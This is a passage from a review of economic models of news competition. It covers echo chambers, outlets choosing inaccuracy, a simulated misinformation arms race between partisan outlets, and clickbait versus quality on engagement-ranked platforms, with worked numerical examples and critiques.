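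The source could instead use a soft-news policy, which has two messages. The strong one persuades doubtful readers, and the weaker one, such as "the benefits outweigh the risks", leaves trusting readers just willing to go ahead. With these numbers, the source would send the strong message 70 percent of the time if the vaccine is safe and 30 percent if it isn't. Neither group chooses better than it would without news. If the groups are equally large, the source prefers soft news when it thinks the chance that the vaccine is safe is below about 60 percent. Innocenti shows that the soft-news policy is always the less informative of the two, and that sources choose it when readers' beliefs are far enough apart.

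Another source might oppose vaccination, perhaps because its owner sells alternative treatments. Doubtful readers gain nothing from the source that is trying to persuade them, but they could learn something from the anti-vaccination source, which has to be truthful enough to persuade trusting readers. The reverse is true for trusting readers. Each group would therefore rather follow the source that already agrees with it, because that source's arguments are aimed at the other group.

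Once readers have sorted themselves this way, each source's audience already intends to do what the source wants, and real information could only change some of their minds. So both sources publish nothing informative. Readers have no reason to switch, because the other source is equally uninformative. This is the only equilibrium in which readers with the same beliefs follow the same source.

In Innocenti's model, readers end up in echo chambers, where they hear only opinions like their own, although none of them wants their views confirmed. When readers' beliefs vary more widely, one source may remain informative while the other doesn't, but readers never do better than they could if there were only one source. This conclusion is much bleaker than Chen and Suen's, and it depends heavily on the assumption that each reader follows only one source. If readers could follow both, sorting into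 separate audiences would no longer make the sources uninformative.

The sources' motive matters too. Innocenti contrasts the model with a 2020 one by Knoepfle, in which sources compete for attention itself and end up revealing everything. The comparison suggests that the harm comes from sources that want to influence people, and that earning money from attention could even help. Innocenti also shows that a platform could solve the problem by deciding which readers see which source, so that both sources have someone to persuade and both choose hard news. But this assumes the platform wants readers to be as well informed as possible, which is optimistic for a company that sells advertising.

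### Free entry with equally accurate outlets

Galperti and Trevino disagree with Chen and Suen about what happens when attending to outlets becomes easier. In Galperti and Trevino's model, this changes the number of outlets but not the accuracy of each one.

In this model, each outlet picks one combination of accuracy and clarity. As more outlets enter, each gets less attention, and the kinds that need a larger audience to cover their costs close down. Entry continues until only the most profitable kind is left and just breaks even. All the surviving outlets are then equally accurate and clear, even if readers would have preferred a mixture.

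The type of outlet that survives depends on the cost of producing accurate and clear reports and on how much readers want to know what other people know. A protester looks for news that everyone else has seen, because a rally needs a crowd. A trader may prefer news that others have missed. If paying attention takes less effort, readers read more, and the market supports more outlets of the same type.

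The two models differ partly in what readers can see. Galperti and Trevino's outlets publicly commit to their quality, so one that cut its accuracy would lose attention immediately. Under Chen and Suen's conditions, readers have already decided how much to rely on an outlet when it chooses how good its story will be. News probably lies between the two. A newspaper's readers have a fair idea of its usual standard, but they can't judge today's article before opening it.

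The outcome can be inefficient even when outlets are equally accurate, because their reports can still be less clear than would be best for readers. Galperti and Trevino find that the market works well when outlets report as clearly as they can, and that otherwise a policy favouring clearer outlets could improve the outcome. They suggest that the shift from accurate but difficult news to clear but shallow news may come from people's growing wish to know what others know, or from new ways of producing news, rather than from scarcer attention as such.

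### Lower quality as a way to avoid price competition

In the models described so far, outlets that cut quality either save money or keep an audience from changing its mind. In *Manufactured Ignorance* (Jann and Schottmüller, 2025), accuracy costs nothing and outlets have no political aims, yet they still choose to be inaccurate.

The model has two outlets that charge their readers. Readers want to know both the truth and what the people around them believe, since news gives them something to talk about. In a Pew survey that Jann and Schottmüller cite, 72 percent of Americans said they followed the news partly because they enjoyed discussing it with family, friends and colleagues. Some readers consider only the outlet closer to their tastes, and the rest compare both.

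If both outlets report perfectly, they are almost interchangeable. Readers learn the same thing from either one, so a small difference in price is enough to make them switch. Both outlets have to keep their prices low, so they earn little.

Suppose one outlet, B, now reports with enough error that its readers learn only 80 percent of what there is to know, while outlet A stays perfect. If the error follows a normal distribution and the variance of the subject is 1, B's readers estimate the truth with an average squared error of 0.2, and A's readers with none. But A's readers can no longer tell exactly what B's readers believe, and their guesses about it have an average squared error of 0.16.

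If a reader whose neighbours all follow B switched to A, the more accurate outlet, their knowledge of the facts would improve by 0.2 and their knowledge of the neighbours' opinions would worsen by 0.16. At equal prices, B is therefore the better choice for a reader who cares more than 1.25 times as much about the neighbours' opinions as about the facts. Readers who care less than that have also become less willing to switch. B loses some readers to A, but those who remain are less sensitive to its price, and A can charge more as well.

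Jann and Schottmüller show that, for many parameter values in their model, there is no equilibrium in which both outlets report accurately. When errors follow a normal distribution, there are equilibria in which both outlets are moderately inaccurate, and others in which one is perfectly accurate and the other very inaccurate. All readers are worse off than they would be with two accurate outlets.

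The argument depends on prices, but a higher "price" in the model can also mean more advertising or a worse service. It could therefore apply to a free website that covers its pages with advertisements because its readers won't leave. It applies less well to a market with thousands of outlets, where no single outlet can do much to soften competition.

The models of Jann and Schottmüller and of Galperti and Trevino assume similar readers, who want to know both the facts and what others think, but reach nearly opposite conclusions about variety. Galperti and Trevino's model has many free outlets, each too small to affect the market, so competition makes them alike. Jann and Schottmüller's has two outlets, which know that being alike would cost them money. Even when these two are equally inaccurate, their errors are independent, so their readers are wrong about different things.

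The models also imply different remedies. Jann and Schottmüller argue that a fairness rule could raise accuracy by making outlets more similar, which would force them to compete. In Chen and Suen's model, outlets are already similar, and having more of them draws attention away from each one.

### Content that needs sustained attention

*The attention economy*, a manuscript by Akerlof, Carvalho, Holden and MacMillan (2026), models content that is worth little unless the reader finishes it. According to Capozza and colleagues, firms in the model invest in grabbing attention, and each new firm fragments the attention left for goods that are valuable only after sustained use. Shallow content can then crowd out deeper content, and people can become worse off as it gets cheaper for firms to enter the market.

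An example, separate from their model, shows how sudden this effect could be. A reader has an hour in the evening, and an investigation of the town's finances takes 40 minutes to read and understand. Each outlet's alert takes up five minutes. With four alerts, the reader can still finish the investigation. A fifth leaves only 35 minutes, so the reader doesn't start the investigation. If most readers are in the same position, the investigation loses nearly its whole audience because of the fifth alert, and its publisher has no reason to commission another investigation.

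In Chen and Suen's model, by contrast, adding an outlet usually makes every outlet slightly less accurate, and a reader can make up part of the loss by reading more of them. Reading more short alerts would not replace a lost investigation. A study that compared only the average accuracy of articles could miss that loss, since each alert might be accurate.

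## When does one outlet's misinformation push its rival to do the same?

An outlet has reason to copy a rival's misinformation when the rival is gaining influence at its expense and copying is the quickest way to win that influence back. Amini and colleagues model this contest in a 2025 *Science Advances* article (preprint 2024). In each period of their model, every outlet chooses between a factual story and misinformation, whereas the outlets in Chen and Suen's model become vaguer as rivals enter but do not lie.

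### Two camps and 500 readers

The model is a computer simulation with 500 readers and 10 outlets. Readers' opinions range from near −1 (far left) to near 1 (far right) and are evenly spread at the start. The outlets' positions never change. Two players, Left and Right, each decide what the five outlets on their side publish, so each player has 32 possible combinations in every period.

In each period, a reader's opinion moves a tenth of the way towards an average of other readers' opinions and a tenth of the way towards an average of the outlets' positions, and also changes by a small random amount. Both averages give more weight to views close to the reader's own. The weights on the ten outlets add up to one, so an outlet can gain influence over a reader only by taking it from other outlets.

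Both players want readers on their side, and above all readers with strong views. A reader at position x adds this amount to Right's score and subtracts it from Left's:

score = sin(πx/2)⁵

A reader at 1 counts for 1, a reader at 0.5 for about 0.18 and a reader at 0.3 for about 0.02. Amini and colleagues used a fifth power in the weighting because moderate readers can easily change sides. The game is zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player adds up its scores over time, with later scores discounted. Players face no direct penalty for misinformation, but it weakens their influence later.

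### What a false story gains and costs

After each story, an outlet's credibility becomes λ × old credibility + (1 − λ) × action, where the action is 1 for a factual story and 0 for misinformation. Suppose λ, the measure of public memory, is 0.8, and an outlet with a perfect score publishes a false story, then a factual one, then another false one:

- Period 1: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80
- Period 2: 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.84
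- Period 3: 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.672

The factual story restores only 0.04 of the 0.20 the outlet had lost. If the outlet kept alternating, its score would eventually fluctuate around 0.5, the share of its stories that are factual. Every outlet starts with a perfect score, so early lies work best. In Shapiro's model, by contrast, a new seller has to lose money while it builds a reputation. The article's main text gives no value for λ or the discount factor, although both affect how much a later loss of credibility matters.

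An outlet's weight with a reader depends on how far apart their opinions are and on what the outlet publishes:

weight = exp(−5 × f × g × distance)

f = 1 + η × action

g = 1 + ζ × (1 − credibility/2 − action/2) × (1 − s)

The function exp(−x) equals 1 when x is 0 and shrinks towards 0 as x grows, so a larger f or g means less influence. Amini and colleagues set the misinformation gain, η, to 1, which makes f equal to 2 for a factual story and 1 for a false one. A factual story's influence therefore fades twice as fast with distance, so a false story reaches further, including to readers who disagree with the outlet.

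The credibility gain, ζ, is the penalty that sceptical readers impose on unreliable outlets and stories. Its standard value is 2. A reader's susceptibility, s, runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.6. A reader with s = 1 ignores both the outlet's record and the story's accuracy, and so imposes no penalty.

The table applies these formulas to an outlet 0.2 away from the reader, before the model rescales the weights to add up to one.

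| Outlet's credibility | Story | Trusting reader (s = 1) | Average reader (s = 0.6) | Sceptical reader (s = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factual | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1 | False | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | Factual | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | False | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0 | Factual | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0 | False | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

At the standard settings, a false story has at least as much influence as a factual one from the same outlet, even on the most sceptical reader. Lying hurts the outlet only later, by lowering its credibility. With an average reader, a false story has 1.8 times the weight of a factual one if the outlet is fully credible, and 2.7 times if it has no credibility left. An outlet with no credibility left therefore has more reason to keep lying, just as an outlet with little future income does in the honesty condition.

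### Players who usually choose the better option

Amini and colleagues use quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (1995) to allow for mistakes. In an ordinary equilibrium, players never choose a worse option. Here, they choose better options more often but not always, and each expects the others to do the same. In the version Amini and colleagues use, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to exp(τ × payoff), where τ measures how rational the player is.

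If misinformation would earn a player 1.0 and factual reporting 0.9, the player chooses misinformation 52 percent of the time when τ is 1, 73 percent when τ is 10, and more than 99.9 percent when τ is 100. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that as the errors shrink to zero, the result approaches an ordinary equilibrium.

This flexibility makes the concept hard to test. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that without further assumptions the concept can fit any pattern of behaviour in games where each player chooses once. Amini and colleagues assume a specific form for the errors, but they don't estimate τ from real outlets' decisions. They set it to 10 because that value gives a result close to an ordinary equilibrium while keeping the computation stable.

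Random mistakes don't seem to explain the misinformation in Amini and colleagues' results, since strategies became more extreme and public opinion more polarised when players were more rational (higher τ). The results at low τ are less convincing. They depend on the assumption that a completely irrational player publishes falsehoods half the time, but Amini and colleagues concede that a careless outlet might be honest apart from its errors.

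The full game is too large to solve exactly, so they trained a program to approximate each player's best strategy. They then limited each player to nine patterns of behaviour across its outlets. In many of the later experiments, each player keeps one pattern throughout. This smaller game has a single equilibrium, but that equilibrium depends on the nine patterns they chose and on payoffs they estimated from 500 simulations.

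### Partisan outlets lie and centrist ones stay credible

Amini and colleagues first assumed that each outlet's publishing habits were fixed. When all the outlets reported facts with only occasional errors, readers' opinions moved towards consensus, and centrist outlets received the most attention. When partisan outlets published far more misinformation than centrist ones, opinions split into separate camps, and partisan outlets received the most attention despite their poor reputations. Readers of all kinds believed these outlets at first. As the outlets lost credibility, sceptical readers drifted back to the centre, while susceptible ones stayed.

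When the players chose for themselves, they settled on a similar division. Each spread misinformation mainly through its most partisan outlets and kept its centrist outlets credible. The partisan outlets used their initial credibility to gather committed supporters early, while the centrist outlets were more useful for influencing readers on the other side.

When the players fully controlled every outlet, they pushed each one's credibility close to 0 or 1. Real reputations vary more gradually. Amini and colleagues suggest this is because outlets with similar politics pick up one another's stories, which brings their reputations closer together, and because political parties control only part of what outlets publish.

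The players' goal also encourages division. A player values one reader at the extreme more than five readers halfway there, so it gains most by building a group of committed supporters. A player who only wanted a majority of readers on its side would value mild and fervent supporters equally, and might have less reason to sacrifice any outlet's credibility.

### How one side's lies affect the other's

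Amini and colleagues had Right depart from its equilibrium strategy while Left played its best response. When Right spread more misinformation, Left's best response was to spread more too, so readers heard more falsehoods from both sides. When Right avoided misinformation, it lost influence.

Part of the reason is visible in a single period. When an average reader is halfway between two fully credible outlets, 0.2 from each, and both publish factual stories, each outlet has half of the influence. If one publishes a false story, its share rises to 65 percent and the other's falls to 35. If the other then does the same, each returns to 50 percent, but both have lower credibility.

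But lying adds 15 percentage points to an outlet's share whatever its rival does, raising it from 50 to 65 if the rival is honest and from 35 to 50 if the rival lies. Since the immediate gain is the same in both cases, the stronger response in the simulations must come from something that builds up over time.

Another of their simulations suggests a possible explanation. When one side started with fewer supporters, it used more misinformation than the other and kept a smaller camp of its own. A side whose rival has just won over readers with false stories is in a similar position. Amini and colleagues don't test this explanation directly.

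The arms race also starts with a mistake. At equilibrium, each player already spreads the amount of misinformation that serves it best, so a player who spreads more should expect to do worse, and Amini and colleagues say it is unclear why one would. In their simulations, different starting levels of credibility led back to the same equilibrium, which suggests that the escalation has a limit. They caution that their method tends to find local equilibria, in which each player's strategy beats similar alternatives but not necessarily all alternatives, so the return to one equilibrium and the size of the players' responses to each other are uncertain.

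They warn that a hostile actor could set off the escalation by introducing a disreputable outlet on either side, and call the outcome "lose-lose" for the players. But in a zero-sum game one player's loss is the other's gain, so both can't lose, though readers do. For the same reason, the two players couldn't both gain from a truce, as rival newspapers might if lies were driving readers away from news altogether.

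Amini and colleagues also argue that supporting a biased but accurate outlet would push its competitors towards factual reporting. Such an outlet would probably need a backer who cared more about accuracy than winning, because a player that avoids misinformation loses influence in their simulations.

### When credibility matters enough, the pattern reverses

The outlets' behaviour depends on how the misinformation gain compares with the credibility gain. When Amini and colleagues set both to zero, so that what outlets published made no difference to their influence, opinions converged. As they raised the misinformation gain, the outlets used more misinformation and opinions became more polarised.

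A low enough misinformation gain or a high enough credibility gain reversed the equilibrium. The players then kept their partisan outlets credible and spread misinformation more often through centrist ones. They built their camps from sceptical readers, who gathered around partisan outlets because those were the only credible ones left. Polarisation was lowest near the point where the pattern changed, so it could fall and then rise again as the public cared more about credibility.

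In the 2024 preprint, Amini and colleagues reported that readers' exposure to misinformation rose sharply after the flip because centrist outlets lied more often. The published article omits that claim and instead tracks the outlets' average credibility there. In the preprint's model, readers judged only an outlet's record, not the story itself, so the earlier result may not hold in the published model.

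Amini and colleagues conclude that lowering the misinformation gain works better than raising the credibility gain. Part of the reason is that, in the weight formula, the credibility gain has no effect on a fully trusting reader, however large it is, and susceptible readers are the main audience of partisan outlets. Raising it also can't reform an outlet that has no credibility left, because sceptical readers discount its true stories as well. With the misinformation gain at 1, such an outlet always has more influence when it lies. For a trusting reader 0.2 away, a false story has 2.7 times the weight of a factual one when the misinformation gain is 1, and 1.2 times when it is 0.2.

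In the model, debunking false stories lowers the misinformation gain, and holding outlets publicly accountable raises the credibility gain. Debunking works better in the simulations, but it is harder to carry out because most of it comes from centrist or opposing outlets, which have little influence on the readers who need it. Amini and colleagues think it could work if it came from outlets on the readers' own side. Public accountability reaches sceptical readers in the centre more easily.

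### Readers who are harder to fool

Teaching people to judge news critically makes them less susceptible to misinformation. In the simulations, this reduced polarisation but also led outlets to publish more misinformation. The sceptical readers formed a large group in the centre that falsehoods barely affected, so the outlets competed harder for the remaining susceptible readers.

Amini and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how this affects readers' exposure. In a figure caption in the published article, they report that less susceptible communities are exposed to more misinformation, but in the accompanying text they report that overall exposure falls.

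Either result is possible because of how exposure is measured. A reader's exposure score rises with the number of false stories and falls with the reader's distance from the outlets that publish them. A false story from an outlet 0.2 away adds 0.37 before averaging, and one from an outlet 0.8 away adds only 0.02. If readers move towards the centre, away from partisan outlets, their exposure can fall even though those outlets publish false stories more often.

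The preprint describes both effects. Exposure falls as readers become less susceptible, then jumps when they become so sceptical that the pattern reverses and centrist outlets start to lie. The published article mentions a sudden change at that point only in the outlets' average credibility. Its caption and text may describe different parts of the range of susceptibility, though Amini and colleagues don't say so.

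The public discussion left out this uncertainty. Scimex's *News sources sharing misinformation can lead to an arms race*, which carries the journal publisher's news release, quotes Amini and colleagues' support for media education but doesn't mention that outlets might respond with more misinformation. The model also keeps each reader's susceptibility constant, although inattentive readers might check more if they knew false stories were common. Amini and colleagues note the opposite risk, that repeated exposure could make people more susceptible.

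### The comparison with real outlets

Amini and colleagues compare their main equilibrium with ratings of 223 news sources by Ad Fontes Media, an American company that scores outlets for reliability and political bias. In both, centrist outlets are the most reliable and the most partisan outlets are the least. This resemblance matters for their policy advice because it is their evidence that real media are in the state before the flip.

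However, the two measures differ, because credibility in the model settles at the share of an outlet's stories that are factual, while the company's reliability score also depends on how much analysis and opinion the outlet publishes. Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Content Analysis Methodology Paper*, explain that the company scores reliability from 0 to 64, with factual reporting at 48 or above, analysis from 32 to 48 and opinion from 24 to 32. Only scores below 16 mean that the analysts judged the content misleading or false. An outlet that published only honest opinion pieces might score 28, or 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it would have a credibility of 1 in the model.

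The company's way of combining articles may also strengthen the pattern. Articles that are both unreliable and politically biased count for more in an outlet's score, but the company doesn't disclose the exact weights. Suppose an outlet has one article with a reliability of 40 and a bias of 0, and another with a reliability of 20 and a bias of 24. A simple average gives a reliability of 30 and a bias of 12. If the second article counts twice, the outlet's reliability falls to about 27 and its bias rises to 16.

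Amini and colleagues say the ratings are based on random samples of each source's news. But according to Ad Fontes Media's *Methodology*, the samples are small, and analysts choose articles that the outlet displays most prominently.

Another company's ratings would probably rank outlets in a similar order. Lin, Lasser and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* and found that they largely agreed. But even when raters agree, a reliability score doesn't measure how many false stories an outlet publishes. The match is consistent with the model, but it could have other explanations. Partisan outlets might publish more opinion, or attract readers who care less about accuracy.

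### Influence without income

The players in this model seek political influence and earn no money. No outlet can go bankrupt, and the five outlets on each side act as one team. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that real outlets also pursue financial goals and compete with others that share their views. Two websites on the same political side, with nearly the same audience, may be each other's closest rivals for advertising income, but in this model they never compete. The model describes an arms race between political camps and doesn't show that one commercial outlet's clickbait forces another to copy it.

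Outside commentators have often read the model that way. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A study analyses how competition between media outlets can lead them to spread misinformation* (2025), Rubén Rivas de Roca, a journalism professor at the University of Santiago de Compostela, welcomed the model as more structured than most earlier research, which tends to be descriptive. Rivas de Roca also objected that it blurs different kinds of false content and assumes that partisan interests drive the media. Both objections seem right. Rivas de Roca's claim that the study shows prestigious outlets feel pressure to publish poorly verified stories is less convincing, because centrist outlets keep their credibility in the main equilibrium and no outlet in the model has to choose between speed and verification.

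In The Debrief's *Clickbait Nation*, Kathryn Kolaczek, chief executive of the crisis-communications firm Alchemy Communications, said outlets copy exaggerated stories to survive, often without malice, and recommended moving away from advertising. Amini and colleagues say their model can't be used to distinguish outlets that spread misinformation deliberately from those that drift into it through repeated competition. The model also leaves out income, so it can't show whether subscriptions would make outlets more honest.

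The model also assumes that misleading packaging damages an outlet's credibility as much as an outright falsehood, which probably often overstates the damage. Amini and colleagues note that selective framing can shape opinion without damaging trust the way an obvious falsehood does. An outlet that misleads in this way may gain immediately and lose hardly any credibility later.

In *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, Sanesi and Vaccari (2026) model biased sources that are penalized for misrepresenting facts. They find that competition restrains the established source but also adds some distortions.

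The other model, from *A game of information* (Brody, 2026), is also zero-sum. Two sides send the public messages that contain random errors, and only one side can add deliberate misinformation, without the public knowing. The honest side can sometimes make that misinformation backfire by sending clearer information. This works only if the two sides' errors are related, for instance because both rely on the same flawed poll.

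Suppose the correlation between the errors is 0.8, the honest side's signal has a strength of 1 and the dishonest side's has a strength of 0.5. The public then does best to use the weaker message mainly to estimate the error that both share, and to subtract that estimate from the stronger message. If the dishonest side pushes its message in one direction, the public treats the push as part of the shared error and moves its beliefs the other way. The push backfires whenever the weaker signal's strength is less than the correlation times the stronger signal's strength. Here, 0.5 is less than 0.8 times 1.

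A dishonest side that foresaw this could push the other way, so the honest side can't rely on the effect. The honest side also can't lie in Brody's model, so the model can't show whether an honest reply would serve it better than a dishonest one.

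## What happens when creators are paid by the click and ranked by engagement?

When a platform shows people whatever it expects will get the most engagement, creators have to invest effort in whatever raises engagement, which includes both better content and clickbait. In the best-developed model of this choice, higher-quality items also contain more clickbait, such as exaggerated headlines.

In Amini and colleagues' model, outlets reach their readers directly. On a platform, an algorithm selects what each person sees, and a creator whose work it ranks too low has no audience. The ranking rule therefore affects what creators produce.

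### Buying attention separately from quality

*On the strategic use of attention grabbers* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2011) examines what happens when a firm can attract attention with something other than its best work. It models two media firms, such as television channels, that each start with half of the viewers. Each firm chooses which programmes to offer and pays for each one. Viewers stay with their usual channel out of habit. They switch only if the other channel offers something at least as sensational as what they regularly watch and they then find its programmes better overall.

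Suppose live car chases are the most sensational item, the cheapest to make and the one viewers value least. Good programmes cost a channel 20 percent of the value of the whole market, and car chases cost 5 percent. If both channels offered only good programmes, one of them could save money by showing only car chases. It would lose no viewers, because nothing on the other channel would be exciting enough to catch their attention. The other channel could then win those viewers by adding car chases to its good programmes. But once no channel relied on car chases alone, adding them would waste money, and the cycle would start again.

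No fixed choice is stable, so the equilibrium is in mixed strategies, where each channel chooses among several options with set probabilities. With these numbers, a channel offers good programmes alone 60 percent of the time, good programmes with car chases 30 percent of the time, and car chases alone 10 percent of the time. Each option earns it 30 percent of the market's value after costs. Car chases accompany good programmes more often than they replace them, and the money spent on the chases gives viewers nothing they value.

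If car chases cost 1 percent instead of 5, channels add them to good programmes 38 percent of the time instead of 30. This makes it riskier to show car chases alone, so channels do that only 2 percent of the time. Cheaper sensationalism therefore raises the chance that a channel offers good programmes from 90 to 98 percent.

A companion paper, *Consideration Sets and Competitive Marketing* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2011), modeled firms that choose a product and its marketing separately. It reported that there is always an equilibrium in which firms earn no more than they would if consumers considered every product. Eliaz, Gamp and Spiegler (2013) published a correction under the same title, showing that firms can earn more than that when each marketing message catches the attention of only some consumers and these groups overlap in certain ways.

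People in these models compare the two offers before they switch, so attention grabbers can't trick them into choosing something worse. Clickbait is different because the creator is paid when the reader clicks, before the reader can make that comparison.

### Quality and tricks on a ranked platform

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who reach readers through a platform. Each creator makes one item and chooses its quality and how much to use tricks, which raise engagement but make the item worse for the reader. On Twitter, for instance, creators could attract retweets by making a post more offensive, which takes a few changes of wording, or by checking its facts, which takes much longer.

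The simplest version uses q for quality and x for tricks:

engagement = q + x

reader's benefit = α + q − x/t

creator's cost = q + γx

creator's payoff = chance of being shown − cost

Here α is the benefit of reading something made with no effort, compared with doing something else, and t is the reader's tolerance for tricks. The cost of tricks, γ, is always below 1, so tricks raise engagement at a lower cost than quality does. The platform leaves out any item whose benefit to the reader is negative and shows the most engaging of the rest. A creator gains 1 from having an item shown, however good it is.

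With two creators, α = 0, t = 1 and γ = 0.25, the reader accepts an item only if it has no more tricks than quality. A creator who wants an engagement score of 0.8 could reach it with quality alone at a cost of 0.8, or with equal amounts of quality and tricks at a cost of 0.5. Using more tricks than that would be cheaper still, but the reader would refuse the item. The cheapest way to reach any score is therefore to use equal amounts of both. Tricks and quality rise together because a creator who adds tricks must also add quality for the reader to accept the item.

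If both creators choose 0.4 of each, each spends 0.5 and has an even chance of being shown, so neither makes a profit on average. If one of them raised both amounts to 0.41, it would spend 0.5125 and be shown for certain, making a profit of 0.4875. The other would then have reason to go slightly higher, and so on until quality reaches 0.8, where an item costs 1, the full value of being shown. At that point the creator who is behind would rather make no effort, and the leader would then be spending far more than it needs to.

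In equilibrium, each creator picks a quality at random between 0 and 0.8, with every level equally likely, and sets the amount of tricks equal to the quality. An item of quality 0.4 costs 0.5 and wins half the time. One of quality 0.6 costs 0.75 and wins three-quarters of the time. Every level breaks even on average, so neither creator can gain by changing.

Immorlica and colleagues prove that higher-quality items also use more tricks when all readers have the same tolerance for tricks and using them has a cost. If readers' tolerance differs, creators aim at particular groups. The pattern then holds among the items aimed at each group, but it may not hold across the whole platform.

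### Why costlier tricks can lower quality

Immorlica and colleagues find that making tricks harder lowers, rather than raises, the average quality of what readers see. The table applies their formulas to the same example, with two creators and with ten.

| Cost of tricks (γ) | Share of spending that goes to quality | Average quality seen, 2 creators | Average quality seen, 10 creators |
|---|---|---|---|
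| 0 | 100% | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 53% | 0.35 | 0.28 |

Together, the creators spend an average of 1, the full value of being shown, regardless of how much tricks cost. When tricks are free, all of that money goes into quality. When tricks cost more, creators still need them to compete, which leaves less money for quality.

Adding creators also lowers quality, because the same total quality is spread over more items, most of which nobody sees. With ten creators and γ at 0.25, the average item has a quality of 0.08, while the top-ranked item averages 0.42.

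Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, because creators would then spend less working out how to exploit them. But this might not help readers. In the example, any increase in the quality of the item a reader sees comes with an equal increase in tricks, so the reader's benefit is zero at every value of γ. If α is 0.5 instead of 0, readers do slightly better when tricks cost more, even though quality falls, because some creators then use fewer tricks than readers would tolerate.

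### Engagement ranking against random recommendation

Readers can even be worse off than if the platform recommended items at random. Suppose α is 0.5, so that a post made with no effort is still worth reading. Under random recommendation, effort doesn't improve a creator's chances of being shown, so neither creator makes any. The reader gets a benefit of 0.5, and each creator has an even chance of being shown.

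When items are ranked by engagement and γ is 0.25, the item the reader sees has an average quality of 0.43, but the tricks cancel out almost all of its value, leaving the reader with an average benefit of about 0.003. The creators earn nothing.

This result depends on α being positive. If effortless content is worth no more to readers than doing something else, readers who all have the same tolerance get zero benefit under both systems. The result is also about readers' overall benefit, not accuracy. If quality means fact-checking, random recommendation in this example gives readers no fact-checking, while engagement-based ranking gives them some, along with headlines they dislike.

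When readers differ in tolerance, either system can be better for them, and engagement-based ranking can be a poor way to get engagement. If there are ten groups of readers with different tolerances, creators who target one group can each expect to win only about a tenth of the audience, so they spend little on their content. Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with N groups in which the average quality seen is at most 1/N under engagement-based ranking and two-thirds under ranking by quality. In some cases with many groups, ranking by quality also produces more engagement. Platforms can't observe quality directly, but Immorlica and colleagues suggest that they could estimate it by asking some readers for feedback.

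Readers in this model know how good an item is before they decide whether to read it, so tricks annoy them but don't deceive them. Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is a simplification. If readers in the first example noticed only half of the tricks, a creator could use twice as many for the same quality, and readers would be worse off than if they had read nothing.

### The test on Twitter

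To see whether quality and tricks go together in practice, Immorlica and colleagues used Milli and colleagues' survey of 1,730 Twitter users. Participants answered questions about the top ten tweets in their personalised feed, which Twitter ranked by engagement, and the top ten in a chronological feed. Immorlica and colleagues measured tricks by how angry participants thought the tweet's author sounded, on a scale from 0 to 4, and quality by how many favourites the tweet had.

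Angrier tweets tended to have more favourites, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if ranking tweets by anger and by favourites gave the same order, was 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. The correlation was stronger for political tweets than for others, and it was indistinguishable from zero for non-political tweets in the chronological feed. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that the relationship may be weak because participants judged anger by different standards.

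The evidence for the model is weaker still, because a favourite is a form of engagement. If anger makes people favourite tweets, angry tweets will have more favourites without being any better. Many other emotions in the survey, positive and negative, also went with more favourites. In the engagement-ranked feed, the correlation is higher for all tweets together than for political or non-political tweets alone, so part of it probably reflects differences between the two kinds.

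### When income depends on sharing

Readers also influence what other people see by sharing articles. In Liporace (2024), *4 Things Nobody Tells You About Online News*, outlets earn money from views and choose only how much to invest in accuracy, for instance by hiring more journalists. Some readers see an article directly and decide whether to share it with their contacts. They want to share only true news, and each has some private knowledge of the subject, such as whether a vaccinated friend fell ill.

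An outlet has reason to be accurate only if a true article spreads further than a false one. Suppose 1,000 people see an article and share it only if it agrees with what they already know. If their knowledge is right 90 percent of the time, 900 of them share a true article and 100 share a false one. If it is right only 60 percent of the time, the numbers are 600 and 400. At 10 cents a share, a true article earns the outlet $80 more than a false one in the first case and $20 more in the second. A $30 fact-check that turned a false article into a true one would pay for itself only with the better-informed readers. Reporting is therefore weakest for the readers who know least, even though they most need it to be accurate.

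Readers' knowledge also limits how accurate outlets become. Once an outlet is more reliable than its readers' own knowledge, they share its articles, even those that contradict what they believed. Its occasional false articles then spread as widely as its true ones, so it gains nothing from further accuracy. Liporace finds that flagging individual false articles removes this limit, but certifying outlets doesn't.

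The effect of competition depends on how many contacts people have. If 10 percent of readers share a false article and 90 percent share a true one, someone with two contacts who have read the article has a 19 percent chance of receiving it if it is false and a 99 percent chance if it is true. With 20 such contacts, the chance is 88 percent even if the article is false, so a single outlet gains little from publishing true articles.

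A rival outlet can make a false article less likely to reach people. If ten of the 20 contacts have read the rival's true article instead, about nine of them will share it. Each person in the model sees only one article, so someone with these contacts sees the false one only about one time in ten. But a rival also takes some of the readers who would have spread the first outlet's articles, while good reporting costs as much as before. In Liporace's model, competition therefore improves accuracy only when people have enough contacts, and reduces it otherwise.

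### Newsrooms that would rather not use clickbait

The creators in these models object to tricks only because of the money or effort they take. Journalists often object to clickbait because it conflicts with their professional norms, but they also compete with other newsrooms for clicks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two newspapers share 100 readers equally when both use plain headlines, but the platform's ranking gives one of them 65 if it alone uses clickbait. Each editor dislikes using clickbait as much as losing 10 readers. Either editor would still switch to clickbait if the other used plain headlines, because gaining 15 readers outweighs that dislike.

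If the rival uses plain headlines, an editor gets 50 by doing the same and 55 by using clickbait, after subtracting the dislike. If the rival uses clickbait, the editor gets 35 with plain headlines and 40 with clickbait. Clickbait is the better choice either way, so both editors use it and get 40 each, instead of the 50 each would get if both used plain headlines.

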